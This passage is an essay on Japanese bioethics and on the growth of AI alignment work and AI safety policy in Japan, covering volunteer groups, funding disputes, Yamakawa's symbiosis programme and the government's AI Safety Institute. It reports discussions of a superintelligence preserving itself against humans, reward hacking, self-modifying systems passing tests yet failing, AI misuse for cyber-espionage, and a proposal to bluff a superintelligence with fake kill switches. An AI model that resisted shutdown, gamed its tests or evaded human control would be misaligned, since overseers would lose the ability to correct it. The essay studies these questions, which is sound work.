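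Many philosophers answer this objection by saying that human rights set a minimum for everybody and each tradition adds its own requirements. Akabayashi questions what this answer has contributed in practice. He thinks fifty years of argument between universalists and relativists have produced little more than an agreement to avoid the extremes. He wants scholars to replace the terms "global bioethics" and "Asian bioethics" with "Bioethics Across the Globe", and to describe their own countries honestly, including the faults, before judging others. He expects working out this approach to take longer than his lifetime.

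This is good advice for beginning a conversation, but it doesn't settle a disagreement. In a comment on an African researcher's paper against female genital mutilation, Akabayashi himself wrote that it was time for governments there to intervene. He added that people should look carefully at their own customs before criticizing others, and he remains unsure what entitles an outsider to speak. Still, his comment relied on a standard that applied beyond Japan.

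Japan was partly responsible for the superficial discussion at UNESCO. Over dinner before one meeting in Paris, Japanese foreign ministry officials told Akabayashi that the next day's topics had nothing to do with Japan, so he didn't need to say anything.

### Why few people abroad read the Japanese arguments

More than a hundred books on brain death appeared in Japan between 1985 and the early 1990s. In *How a Japanese Philosopher Encountered Bioethics*, Morioka recalls reading the English-language literature as a graduate student during those years. With rare exceptions, such as the philosopher Hans Jonas, its authors assumed that a brain-dead patient was dead, and they seldom mentioned the family at the bedside.

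In 1997 the American physician Robert Truog published his doubts about brain death, and two collections of critical essays had appeared by 2000. In one, Robert Veatch proposed letting patients choose their own definition of death within reasonable limits. Japan had passed a law allowing such a choice two years before his proposal. Morioka called the new Western debate "a strange scene" for a Japanese bioethicist, because its points had long been familiar in Japan. He thought Americans and Europeans did not know this "mainly because of the language barrier".

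But Japanese scholars had crossed the language barrier in the other direction. At Chiba University in the 1980s, two professors had graduate students translate English papers on bioethics, though most of the students specialized in Kant, Hegel or Heidegger and did not want to become bioethicists. Their anthology appeared in 1988. A Japanese student who wanted to enter the field had to know the American literature, while an American could have a full career in it without knowing the Japanese literature existed. This difference in incentives probably mattered as much as the language.

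Timing also mattered, because Morioka's English article on the Japanese debate came out in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2001, when American readers already had doubts of their own. Johnson (2024) went further, citing the article in a conference poster and praising Japan's law as "far more protective of both majority and minority perspectives". That description fits the 1997 law better than the revised one. Other Japanese ideas have spread less. Morioka wrote in 2015 that mainstream English-language bioethics had not yet taken up "inner eugenic thought" or Tanaka's "swaying of the confused self".

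### A Confucian proposal for global bioethics

In *Lessons from li* (2025), Jecker and Chung revived the argument for Asian values in a milder form. They call mainstream bioethics WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), citing in part a study of the most cited articles in bioethics journals from 1975 to 2014. Their blog post *Confucian-inspired global bioethics* reports that 84.5% of these articles came from the United States, Britain or Canada. *Lessons from li* gives 84.5% for the United States alone and 65.3% for Britain and Canada, which adds up to more than 100%, so the blog post is more likely to be right. Its figure is also closer to another count they cite, in which the three countries produced about 77% of 4,029 articles in nine journals between 1990 and 2003. Both studies counted journal articles, so they would have missed the hundred Japanese books on brain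 death.

Jecker and Chung draw on *li*, the Confucian virtue of ritual propriety and decorum, to argue for civility, tolerance and humility between moral traditions. They object to judging other traditions by the standards of one. For example, scholars in Hong Kong had pointed out that Confucian ethics includes children's duties to care for their parents, and that governments should support those duties. Beauchamp and Childress answered that such duties were "certainly within the bounds" of their common morality. Jecker and Chung think this answer judges Confucian ethics by the four principles. Beauchamp and Childress could reply that Jecker and Chung also expect every tradition to meet standards of tolerance and respect.

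They say Confucians tend to base a person's moral worth on social roles and relationships, while Western philosophers tend to base it on mental capacities. So they want the World Health Organization to recognize the value of relationships between people and AI systems in its guidance on AI in health care. They also want its abortion guidelines, which are now based only on individual rights, to mention that a fetus exists within a woman's body and a future family. On climate change, they want policymakers to value people's relationship with nature as well as what nature provides.

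Jecker and Chung consider two earlier objections to such contrasts. The economist Amartya Sen stressed how much East Asian countries differ from one another, and the bioethicist Jing-Bao Nie warned that focusing on differences reinforces stereotypes. Jecker and Chung reply that they are describing the field in abstract terms and leave out many details. They add that families still pass on Confucian values, even where schools no longer do.

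The reply is reasonable for a survey of the field but not for a guideline, whose writers have to choose particular words. Tanaka, for example, blamed society as well as the woman for an abortion. That is a relational view in Jecker and Chung's sense, but she still wanted the state to stay out of the decision. An official who added a sentence about family relationships to the abortion guidelines could not be sure she would have welcomed it.

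## How AI alignment reached Japan, 2018 to 2026

Some Japanese researchers had been discussing AI alignment, another subject from abroad, for several years by the time Jecker and Chung revived the argument for Asian values in 2025. Victoria Krakovna went to Tokyo to speak about AI safety research and found Japanese researchers more willing than Western ones to talk about human-level AI and machine consciousness, though most cared more about the near-term ethics of AI (*Tokyo AI & Society Symposium*, 2017).

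Esa Koskinen's *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* dates the country's first AI safety gatherings to 2018. That June, Koichi Takahashi, a computational biologist at the research institute RIKEN, gave a talk on possible futures of machine intelligence to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. An English version, *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book on AI that far exceeds human abilities. Naozumi Mitani, a philosopher at Shinshu University, taught a course on the same book.

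Japanese academics and officials had been discussing AI governance since about 2015. But *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (Takahashi, 2024) observed that they had concentrated on immediate problems such as bias, privacy and copyright, and that few Japanese researchers worked on alignment.

### The conference of March 2023

The first large attempt to change this was the Japan AI Alignment Conference, held in Tokyo on 11 and 12 March 2023 by Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, and Araya, a Tokyo company that works on AI and neuroscience. The organizers wanted to explain the problem of controlling AI to Japanese researchers, prompt new research, and let Western researchers hear Japanese ideas. At best, they hoped to start a conversation that would continue without them, and more realistically, to meet two or three people eager to work on alignment.

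The conference's organizers had planned for 30 to 40 people, but 65 took part. Of these, 27 came from Japan, 21 came from the West, and 17 joined online. More might have come if RIKEN had not held a large event that weekend. In a survey, 91% of respondents said they would recommend the conference to a friend. Nearly all those from Japan felt they had learned something about alignment, and most respondents expressed urgency and concern. Western participants found the event less useful, and one found it no use. The respondents had all chosen to spend a weekend on the subject, so they were probably more receptive than other researchers.

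Most participants could follow the talks, but some could not. The organizers attributed this to differences in "language and ontology", where ontology meant basic assumptions about what exists, such as what counts as a mind. Their simple explanation was that Japanese people are more optimistic about technology and expect AI to live in harmony with humans. Their more elaborate one was that ideas from Buddhism and Shinto lead Japanese thinkers to conclude that a superintelligence would be conscious and aligned by default.

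One weekend is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. The organizers also admitted to problems with audio-visual equipment they had bought at the last minute, which would make any unfamiliar argument harder to follow. They planned two modest changes, using less technical language and rewriting the introductory slides.

Some of the interest lasted. Participants set up an online discussion channel that soon had nearly 150 members, volunteers began translating texts on alignment, and Araya hired at least one researcher to work on it full time.

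### The groups outside government

AI Safety Tokyo began two months before the conference. Its founder, Blaine William Rogers, a machine-learning engineer who speaks Japanese, knew of nobody else in the country who wanted to work on AI safety, and paid the costs himself. In its first year the group held 47 weekly study meetings, typically with seven people. Of the 52 people who came, 31 came back. Rogers then offered to sell an "impact certificate" for the year, which lets a donor pay for good work after it is done, but nobody bid.

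By 2025 the group had reached about 100 people, mostly mid-career professionals and academics. AI Safety Tokyo noted in an update for donors that Open Philanthropy, which funded Muehlhauser's study, had mentioned the group on its website as the kind of work it would like to fund but had never given it money. Rogers moved back to Britain in late 2024. The group continued, but it now meets monthly.

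The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) grew out of the conference. Takahashi chairs it, and Araya's chief executive, Ryota Kanai, is a co-founder. By June 2024 about 100 people were active in its online workspace, writing mainly in Japanese. In July it launched an introductory course on alignment that Takahashi described as the first in Japanese, though Masayuki Nagai of Effective Altruism Japan was already running an online study group. Takahashi gave ALIGN eighteen months to make alignment and safety "a normal part of public discussion, research, and policy consideration in Japan". It does not seem to have succeeded, since Koskinen wrote in 2026 that Japanese politicians and the public had hardly heard of the gravest risks from AI.

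Shiba AI Lab, the largest of the groups, does technical research, and its members have presented work at ICML and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences. Koskinen, who is now AI Safety Tokyo's volunteer director, gives these figures for 2026:

| Group | Main work | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiba AI Lab | Technical research | About 35 researchers | Almost none |
| AI Safety Tokyo | Monthly seminars, governance work, conferences | 6 board members | Almost none |
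| ALIGN | Monthly panel talks, raising awareness among researchers | 6 board members | Almost none |
| AGI Hub | Explaining the risks of AI to the public | 4 board members | $1,250 a month for one employee |
| TARA Tokyo | Teaching ARENA, a technical safety course | 3 part-time assistants | About half a full-time salary |

About 25 more researchers work independently, also with almost no money. Koskinen counts the equivalent of 2.5 full-time paid posts across all these groups, so nearly everyone in the table is a volunteer.

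The Technical AI Safety Conference was the field's most visible event in Japan. AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon Research, a Tokyo AI laboratory, ran it in Tokyo in April 2024 and April 2025. *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025* (2025) lists 169 attendees for the second event. In 2026 the conference moved to Oxford, where Noeon partnered with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. None of the eight speakers announced in *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* (2026) worked at a Japanese institution, and the governance panel was about the United States, China and the European Union.

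Koskinen blames the move on a lack of money in Tokyo. This may be right, but people had moved too. Rogers, who had hosted the Tokyo conferences, was now in Britain, working for Noeon, and moderated a panel in Oxford.

Universities have taken up alignment on a small scale. *AI alignment language* (Tamori, Yoshizawa and Mogi, 2024), given at the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's conference, presents a programming language in which developers could state an AI system's goals and ethics. Takashi Ishida's *Join our group at UTokyo!* describes a University of Tokyo group that studies alignment and reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits flaws in how its trainers score it. The group has six members: Ishida, one postdoctoral researcher, three graduate students and an assistant.

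In 2026 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI founded a laboratory to work on AI that improves itself. Sakana argues in *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* that Japan needs efficient methods because it has much less computing power than the biggest American and Chinese companies. It acknowledges some risks, including that a system's changes to itself might pass tests and then fail in practice, and it promises to publish negative results (heise online's *AIs that program themselves*). It is also hiring, which the safety groups cannot afford to do.

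### The Japanese words for alignment and safety

Japanese writers generally leave "alignment" in katakana, as *araimento*. Garages already used the word for wheel alignment, so a newcomer is unlikely to guess that it has to do with human intentions. In *The ABCs of AI Alignment* (2025), a Japanese guide for beginners, a rabbit character complains that the word sounds difficult.

For "safety", as for "bioethics", writers can choose between a borrowed word, *sēfuti*, and a Japanese one, *anzensei*. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), which the government founded in 2024, uses both. Its Japanese name contains *sēfuti*, and so does the title of its annual report, *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). But its invitation to a meeting in January 2026, *Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI 開催のお知らせ*, uses *anzensei*. AI Safety Tokyo used *sēfuti* to advertise its 2024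 conference. ALIGN director Yusuke Hayashi (2025) put *araimento* and *anzensei* on the same slide.

*Anzensei* is the ordinary word for the safety of a medicine or a machine, so it suggests a property that somebody can test and certify. *Sēfuti* sounds more like the name of a specialist field from abroad, which separates AI safety from ordinary product safety but gives readers less idea of the danger. These are inferences from everyday usage, and writers who use both words may not intend any difference.

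A third word, *kyōsei*, means living together, or symbiosis. Tohoku University has a research division whose Japanese name, *AI共生社会研究部門*, refers to a society in symbiosis with AI, though its English name is "Society and AI Research Division". Its web page lists research on alignment and safety, both written in katakana, among its tasks. In alignment, developers adjust the AI to people, whereas in symbiosis both sides may have to change. Takahashi uses the borrowed word "alignment" for both ideas. In the narrow sense, it means making AI follow the intentions of its developers and users, and in the broad sense it means a harmonious society of people and AI systems.

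### Post-Singularity Symbiosis

Hiroshi Yamakawa, a University of Tokyo researcher and a director of ALIGN, made symbiosis into a research programme. His paper *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (2024) starts from the possibility that people will fail to control superintelligence. The singularity is the point at which machines overtake human intelligence. He defines Post-Singularity Symbiosis as a preventive, interdisciplinary field that looks for ways humanity can adapt and survive under a dominant, lasting superintelligence while keeping its current values as far as possible.

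The programme has three premises:

1. Superintelligence will probably arrive, because the technology is becoming feasible and halting its development is difficult.
2. A superintelligence that lasts will want to preserve its own software and hardware. This rests on a hypothesis known as instrumental convergence, which holds that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep itself in existence.
3. People should accept these conditions and preserve what they can of their values.

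Yamakawa accepts that the first premise could be wrong, or that somebody could find a way to control a superior intelligence. In either case, nobody would need the programme, which he calls humanity's last bastion. He therefore considers alignment research valuable but insufficient, and wants other people to prepare for its failure.

He divides the work into three areas. The first is analysis of what a superintelligence might want. For example, researchers would simulate societies of AI systems to see what ethics emerge, and estimate when such a society would no longer need people. The second is guidance, which means influencing a superintelligence that people cannot command, perhaps through a brain-like AI that can interpret between it and them. The third is human adaptation, including education, new political institutions and ten draft principles for survival. One principle is to build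 a decentralized society that no single AI can rule.

One of Yamakawa's proposals under guidance is to make the superintelligence believe that people have kill switches they do not have. He concedes that such methods could destroy trust. The superintelligence might also learn of the bluff, since he published it.

At first Yamakawa and his colleagues played down the programme's Japanese origin. *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024) described the field as independent of any particular culture or ideology, though Yamakawa had admitted that Japanese culture would influence his version of it. A year later, in *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, Yamakawa (2025) treated that culture as an advantage, contrasting the West's "guardrails" and "alignment" with a Japanese tradition of welcoming robots and other non-human beings as companions. He invited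 people to sign a one-sentence statement that humanity's best hope is for humans and AIs to live in symbiosis and protect each other's well-being.

Support grew slowly, so in July 2025 Yamakawa held a meeting for people who were interested but had not signed. The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* lists the speakers' reasons for this reluctance. Some people expect AI to overtake humans too quickly for any partnership, and many are instinctively afraid of a superior intelligence. Employees of AI companies cannot easily contradict their employers' official view that AI is a tool. Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher, added that people from Christian cultures find it hard to accept AI as an equal.

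Matsubara thought that calling AI a tool was compatible with symbiosis. His example was shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Programs now beat every human player, but the champion Sota Fujii trains with them, and professional shogi is more popular than before. The example shows that people can live well with machines that outperform them, but a shogi program plans only within the game.

At the same meeting Yamakawa proposed an "AI immune system", in which friendly AIs would watch and restrain rogue ones. He also proposed a treaty of mutual benefit between humans and AIs. When somebody asked what people could offer in return, he suggested that AIs might learn from the robustness that biological societies have built up over long periods. This is a weak bargaining position, because an AI could learn those lessons from records or from a small number of people.

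One reader of the manifesto objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would first require solving alignment or control, since otherwise it would eventually do something catastrophic. Another reader replied that Yamakawa also wanted more work on alignment and did not assume coexistence would be equal. Yamakawa was also preparing for a superintelligence somewhere between fully aligned and fully hostile.

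That reply defends the 2024 proposal well. It fits the manifesto less well, because Yamakawa announced the manifesto as a vision of humans and AIs pursuing well-being "on equal terms". The immune system has a similar problem, since people would need AIs that reliably took their side, and alignment researchers are trying to produce such AIs.

The programme has had little response abroad. Yamakawa's co-author Yoshinori Okamoto announced its first workshop for 3 March 2025, at a large AI conference in Pennsylvania. On LessWrong, the main English-language forum for alignment, the original proposal received a score of 6 from readers' votes and the manifesto received 7. Okamoto wrote the only comment on the proposal. ALIGN has continued the work in Japan since January 2026 through an Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, which Yamakawa chairs. Its council includes a philosopher of law, a phenomenologist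 and several entrepreneurs (Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter (2026)).

### Whether culture makes Japan relaxed about AI

Yamakawa, Matsubara and the organizers of the 2023 conference believe that Japanese culture makes people friendlier towards AI. Their evidence comes mainly from religion and fiction. In Shinto, spirits inhabit all kinds of natural things, and in the early days of industrial robots, workers held Shinto ceremonies to welcome new machines. Matsubara traces his career to *Astro Boy*, Osamu Tezuka's comic about a robot child. Many of its stories are about civil rights for robots.

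Some survey evidence suggests that Japanese people are optimistic about AI. According to European Business Magazine, fewer than one in ten believe that AI will make the future worse, while more than a third of Americans are pessimistic about it. These figures are second-hand, may come from differently worded questions, and don't explain the optimism. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, an analysis of Japanese policy from the Washington think tank CSIS, separates the social harms that come with any new technology from anxiety about future human-level AI. A general question about the future mixes the two. People who have never heard that AI might escape human control will also sound relaxed about it, whatever their religion.

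Writers disagree about whether Japanese culture makes people at ease with AI or cautious about it, so the culture does not predict much. The World Economic Forum (2024) reported after a meeting in Japan that the country is cautious about adopting AI because of "an aversion to failure and risk". Symbiosis is not a specifically Japanese ideal either. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed it from Beijing two months before the manifesto, in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*.

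Yamakawa is the clearest evidence that this tradition does not necessarily make people complacent. He draws on it more than anyone else in the field, and he thinks superintelligence could be catastrophic. Most respondents at the 2023 conference also came away concerned, which suggests their assumptions had not convinced them that AI would be aligned by default.

In 2023 Harold Godsoe, a technology lawyer and member of AI Safety Tokyo, wrote that abstract arguments for AI safety were unlikely ever to take hold in Japan. He described these as arguments from general premises that a specific disaster has a small chance of happening and must urgently be prevented. He contrasted them with arguments from context, in which AI will very probably disrupt society and people urgently need to find out more. Godsoe admitted that his claim about Japan needed much more support. An economist in Tokyo agreed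 with him, having noticed after a weekend of discussions that nobody he spoke to had ever run a safety-critical system such as an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

Advocates can act on this explanation, unlike the cultural one. But Godsoe suspected that most of the world thinks in context too, so this explanation may not account for anything particular to Japan. Yamakawa, a Japanese researcher, also wrote a programme as abstract as anything in the Western literature. Abstraction is probably a bigger barrier for officials and the public than for researchers. A concrete event did reach the public in 2026, when a major Japanese newspaper reported on its front page a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and discussed scenarios from an American forecast alongside it.

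### The dispute over money and strategy

In 2026 Koskinen spent about 120 hours studying the finances and grant applications of Japan's AI safety groups and independent researchers, and concluded that they needed about $2.1 million more. The estimate is based on each organization's budget and the number of people it could usefully employ, and it excludes J-AISI. With the money, Koskinen expects the field to grow from 2.5 full-time posts to 44 in 2027. A mid-career researcher in Japan earns about $40,000 and costs an employer $60,000 including taxes and insurance, while an entry-level safety researcher in the United States costs an employer at least $105,000.

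The $2.1 million looks slightly low. It comes to about $51,000 for each of the 41.5 new posts, so the plan probably relies on junior staff or on posts that begin partway through the year.

Koskinen argues that the present funding system wastes talent. Winning a grant from a Western funder can take 50 to 200 hours. Koskinen's contacts submitted 20 to 25 applications that year, and only tiny ones for venue fees succeeded. Koskinen knows about a dozen people who came to Japan, did safety research for six months, found no funding and left the field. Koskinen does not expect any of J-AISI's $56 million budget to reach these groups, and proposes a Japanese non-profit that would apply to foreign funders on everyone's behalf and pass the money on.

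In a reply, *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, a research engineer at a Tokyo start-up argued that money will change nothing in a country without a field strategy, meaning a deliberate choice of problems the country is well placed to solve. Singapore, for example, chose the testing and verification of AI systems. Talented researchers have little reason to move to Japan, however good the salary, because outsiders cannot tell which problems J-AISI and the ministries care about.

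Both authors have a stake in the field. Koskinen runs one of the groups that would benefit and calls the figures "estimates by an interested party". The engineer works for a contractor to J-AISI and the Cabinet Office, teaches ARENA in Tokyo, and does research with Shiba AI Lab.

They are partly discussing different people. The engineer mostly criticizes ministries and J-AISI, while Koskinen wants to pay people outside government. Shiba AI Lab's volunteers have presented research at major conferences without a national strategy, but the lack of salaries limits how much they can do. In 2025, AI Safety Tokyo said it was short of people's time and energy more than money, but that money could buy some of that time.

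The engineer has a stronger case on what the money would buy. Koskinen lists unclear research plans among the reasons applications fail, and the argument for Japan depends heavily on low salaries and on people who want to live there. A funder could reasonably ask what 44 people in Tokyo would work on that others are not already doing. Japan's most distinctive answer is Yamakawa's programme, but neither author proposes building on it.

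Koskinen also states a minimum funding level of $426,000, which would clear the groups' operational bottlenecks. A funder who found both arguments partly convincing might start with that amount and ask for a research plan in return. Koskinen would probably then drop the current plan, because such a small sum would be a bad sign for funding after 2027.

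## Japan's AI Safety Institute and AI law

The Japanese government has been raising the budget of its AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), while the country's volunteer safety groups look for money to pay a few salaries. J-AISI writes guidance on how to test AI systems and represents Japan at meetings of similar institutes abroad. It cannot order a company to do anything, and Japan's AI law does not give anyone else that power either.

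### An institute inside an IT agency

Prime Minister Kishida called for an AI safety institute in December 2023, and J-AISI opened in February 2024. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a set of slides on strengthening J-AISI, traces it to the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted a month before Kishida's call. In August 2025 J-AISI (2025) credited both that summit and the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of rules for AI developers that Japan launched as G7 chair. A year later J-AISI (2026) credited only the Hiroshima AI Process. The earlier accounts, which credit the summit, are more convincing, because the Hiroshima rules include no call for countries to found institutes, whereas Britain had just founded one.

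J-AISI's secretariat is within the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which the industry ministry (METI) and the Digital Agency oversee. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in J-AISI's work, along with five public technical organizations, including RIKEN and the IPA. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews policy, and a steering committee under J-AISI's director reviews projects. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo.

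J-AISI says its roles are to support the government with research, testing methods and standards, to collect and share knowledge within Japan, and to work with foreign institutes towards international agreement. It does not license, inspect or ban anything. A ministry that wanted to act against a dangerous product would have to use its own powers, and J-AISI could only advise it.

### What J-AISI means by AI safety

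J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety as a state with four parts, all based on a "human-centric approach". Safety and fairness reduce the risks that AI poses to society, which may be physical, psychological or economic. Privacy prevents the misuse of personal data, security protects systems from attack, and transparency lets people verify how a system works.

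This definition does not mention loss of human control or AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Both could fit under physical risk, but that heading covers any dangerous machine and gives no particular reason to study these two problems. The definition is close to the everyday meaning of *anzensei*, which is product safety that can be checked.

The government's plans have a similar emphasis. Under the Cabinet Office's roadmap of April 2026, J-AISI is to assess whether AI systems help people make chemical and biological weapons, produce deepfakes or infringe copyright, which are all misuse or ordinary legal harms. The same slides describe a fund of about 3 billion yen, set up by the British and Canadian institutes, for research on keeping AI in line with human values. Officials therefore know about alignment research but did not propose a Japanese fund for it.

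### Guides and tools

Most of what J-AISI has published is advice for companies. These are the main items:

| Published | Work | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, revised March 2025 | Guide to evaluation perspectives | Lists what to check in an AI system |
| 2024, revised March 2025 | Guide to red teaming | Explains how to attack your own system to find its weaknesses |
| March 2025 | Report on known attacks | Summarizes attacks described in research papers |
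| September 2025 | AI safety evaluation environment | Free software and test data that put the two guides into practice |
| December 2025 | Data quality guidebook | Explains how to keep the data behind an AI system reliable |
| January 2026 | Incident response book | Explains how to limit the damage when an AI system goes wrong |
| March 2026 | Chief AI Officer guides | Explain how to appoint and support an executive in charge of AI |

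Engineers building a chatbot to answer patients' questions, for example, could take a list of concerns from the first guide, such as harmful answers and leaks of personal data. They could follow the second guide to try to provoke such answers, and run the free software instead of writing every test themselves. If the chatbot did badly, they would decide whether to fix it. They would not have to send J-AISI the results, and patients would not see a certificate, though the government hopes to have a certification scheme within about three years.

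This is useful to a company that wants to be careful but doesn't know how. J-AISI developed the software because it found that turning the guides into tests took specialist knowledge and much trial and error. About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements.

The Cabinet Office said that J-AISI relied on other organizations for this work. The National Institute of Informatics made a dataset for safer Japanese-language output, and officials gave it to other countries under J-AISI's name. J-AISI also paid NEC and others to build a tool that automatically checks for harmful output, then published the tool as its own. Government laboratories had the expertise, but J-AISI used their results without directing their research. The Cabinet Office blamed J-AISI's small staff and budget, and concluded that the institute had ended up producing only guides for companies.

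### Whether J-AISI has tested frontier models

As of late 2026, J-AISI does not appear to have tested a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) on its own. Such testing needs secure computers, skilled staff and access to the model. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office said that J-AISI had too few people and resources to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself. J-AISI was also not checking models for hidden backdoors or for attempts to steer users' opinions. Under the roadmap, it is due to build a testing facility in the fiscal year to March 2027 and use it over the following two years.

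J-AISI belongs to a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, and leads the network's work on joint testing. In mid-2025, the network published reports on two rounds of tests, one of them on evaluating language models in many languages. The tests were meant to improve testing methods and did not determine whether a particular model was safe to release.

J-AISI reorganized during 2026. In March its secretariat had six teams, for strategy, frameworks, technology, security, standards and practical use. By July its slides showed three teams, including one for evaluation and research.

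J-AISI must also persuade developers to give it access to their models, which may be harder than getting equipment and staff. On 29 October 2025 it signed a memorandum with Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. They agreed to share information on evaluation, develop tests together and exchange views on where AI is going. Anthropic's chief executive visited Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi the same day. The Cabinet Office's summary of the memorandum does not mention access to models before their release.

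In December 2025 the digital committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) urged the government to give J-AISI a much larger role, as a body that the world's AI developers would commission to test frontier models before launch. Britain's institute already has early access to such models, but it cannot take that access for granted. *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*, in Japan Today, reports that Britain's AI minister had to confirm in October 2026 that the institute would keep its access, after reports that the White House had restricted it. J-AISI would depend on the same companies and on the US government, and would have less experience to offer in return.

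Models made in Japan would be easier for J-AISI to obtain. According to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026), Japan will reportedly invest about $6 billion in a model to be built by a consortium called Noetra. J-AISI could practise on such a model, but the government is mostly worried about cyberattacks assisted by foreign models.

### Thirty staff, and how to reach two hundred

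J-AISI had 31 staff in the spring of 2026 by the Cabinet Office's count, which includes people who also hold posts elsewhere. Britain's institute had about 200. In January 2026 METI, one of the two bodies that oversee the IPA, wrote in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) that J-AISI was too weak in staff and budget to do its job properly.

| Target | Date | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Fiscal 2026 | LDP committee; Cabinet Office roadmap |
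| 100 | By fiscal 2028 | Cabinet Office roadmap |
| About 200, to match Britain | None given | Prime Minister Takaichi, 19 December 2025 |

The roadmap therefore reaches only half of the prime minister's figure after three years, and by then Britain may have moved on to its own target of 300.

J-AISI's funding has grown faster than its staff. It received 380 million yen in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget and 8.8 billion yen in the fiscal 2025 one, about 23 times as much. The second sum is the $56 million that Koskinen does not expect to reach the volunteer groups. Governments pass supplementary budgets one at a time, so J-AISI cannot count on a similar sum every year. The LDP committee asked for a regular annual grant from METI and the Cabinet Office. It also asked for the Cabinet Office to share responsibility for J-AISI, which would require a change in the law.

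To find people quickly, the Cabinet Office asked ministries in February 2026 to lend J-AISI 13 officials for one to two years each. Five would write guidelines for fields such as health care and robotics, and work on data quality and certification. Three would handle administration and three security. One would handle relations with foreign institutes, and one would handle a survey of how people use AI. J-AISI is hiring researchers separately to do the technical work.

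An advantage of secondment is that it gives ministries their own AI experts. The LDP committee wanted every ministry to send someone because AI now affects all of them. An official who returns to the health ministry after two years at J-AISI will know what an evaluation can and cannot show, and whom to contact.

But when secondees leave, J-AISI loses what they have learned. An official who arrived in July 2026 will leave by July 2028, before the end of the period the roadmap sets for J-AISI's first evaluations. Secondees also return to ministries that decide their next posts. Some of these ministries promote the AI industry, so an official may be reluctant to publish a finding that embarrasses their ministry. This is an inference from how secondment works, and nothing suggests it has happened at J-AISI.

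J-AISI describes two further problems. Restrictions on civil servants' pay make it hard to recruit AI specialists, who are scarce everywhere, and the LDP committee wants to let it pay above the civil service scale. J-AISI is also a "virtual organization", whose members work under different rules on handling information and answer to several layers of management. It says this makes it hard to respond quickly and flexibly. This arrangement could also deter developers from handing over unreleased models, and the Cabinet Office plans to use Japan's security clearance system to protect information about them.

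### The AI Promotion Act

In May 2025 the Diet passed the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology, which came fully into force on 1 September 2025. The government calls it the AI Act, but it has little in common with the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and sets binding requirements for others.

Most of the duties in the Act fall on the government. It must write a basic plan for AI, set up a headquarters of ministers under the prime minister, and issue guidelines on the proper development and use of AI. Companies that develop or use AI have a duty to cooperate with government measures, and the public is asked to take an interest in AI. Under Article 16, the government must gather information, look into cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give guidance and advice. The Act contains no fines, and developers do not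 need permission to release a model.

For example, if a company ran a service that makes sexual deepfakes of real people, officials could investigate it under Article 16, with technical help from J-AISI, and advise it to stop. If the company refused, the Act would give officials no further powers. Victims would have to rely on other laws, such as defamation law, and the police would have to use criminal law. By contrast, a doctor who breaks even an administrative guideline on medical research can lose public funding.

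The government issued its guidelines under the Act on 19 December 2025. The older AI Guidelines for Business, which J-AISI helps two ministries update, remain in place. Both sets of guidelines are voluntary.

### Two Basic Plans in seven months

The Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. Its slogan was "Japan Rebooted" through "Trustworthy AI", and it presented AI as an answer to a shrinking population, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages. According to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*, the draft plan also mentioned risks such as crime and disinformation, and called for J-AISI's staff to double "immediately".

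The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* followed in July 2026. Officials explained that the situation had changed within six months because of AI agents, systems that make a plan, carry it out, check the result and revise the plan without step-by-step instructions. They feared that such agents could find weaknesses in computer systems and attack them on their own. According to the Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, they had in mind models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In April, the Cabinet Office had already included a slide on Anthropic's report that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude for cyber-espionage, with people doing only 10–20% of the work.

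Officials also had an economic reason, because by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in its use of AI and in private investment. They responded to both worries in the second plan, which is more ambitious about spreading AI and puts more emphasis on its dangers. It calls for every organization to rethink its work assuming AI will be part of it, and for Japan to avoid depending too much on any one country or company.

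Three changes matter most for safety. The government now wants J-AISI to evaluate frontier models to prevent threats to national security, and to pass the results to ministries so they can change their rules. It also promises to keep reviewing the AI Act, which had been fully in force for only ten months. Finally, it calls its overall approach "responsible agile governance", which combines changes to rules, controls built into the technology, and better management within organizations.

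The second plan divides the dangers of AI agents into technical risks, such as large failures caused by chains of malfunctions; social risks, such as lost jobs and unclear responsibility; and national security risks, such as autonomous cyberattacks. This list comes closer to loss of control than J-AISI's definition does, but an agent that attacks computers on its own may still be doing what its user wanted, and the government's main response is stronger cyber defence.

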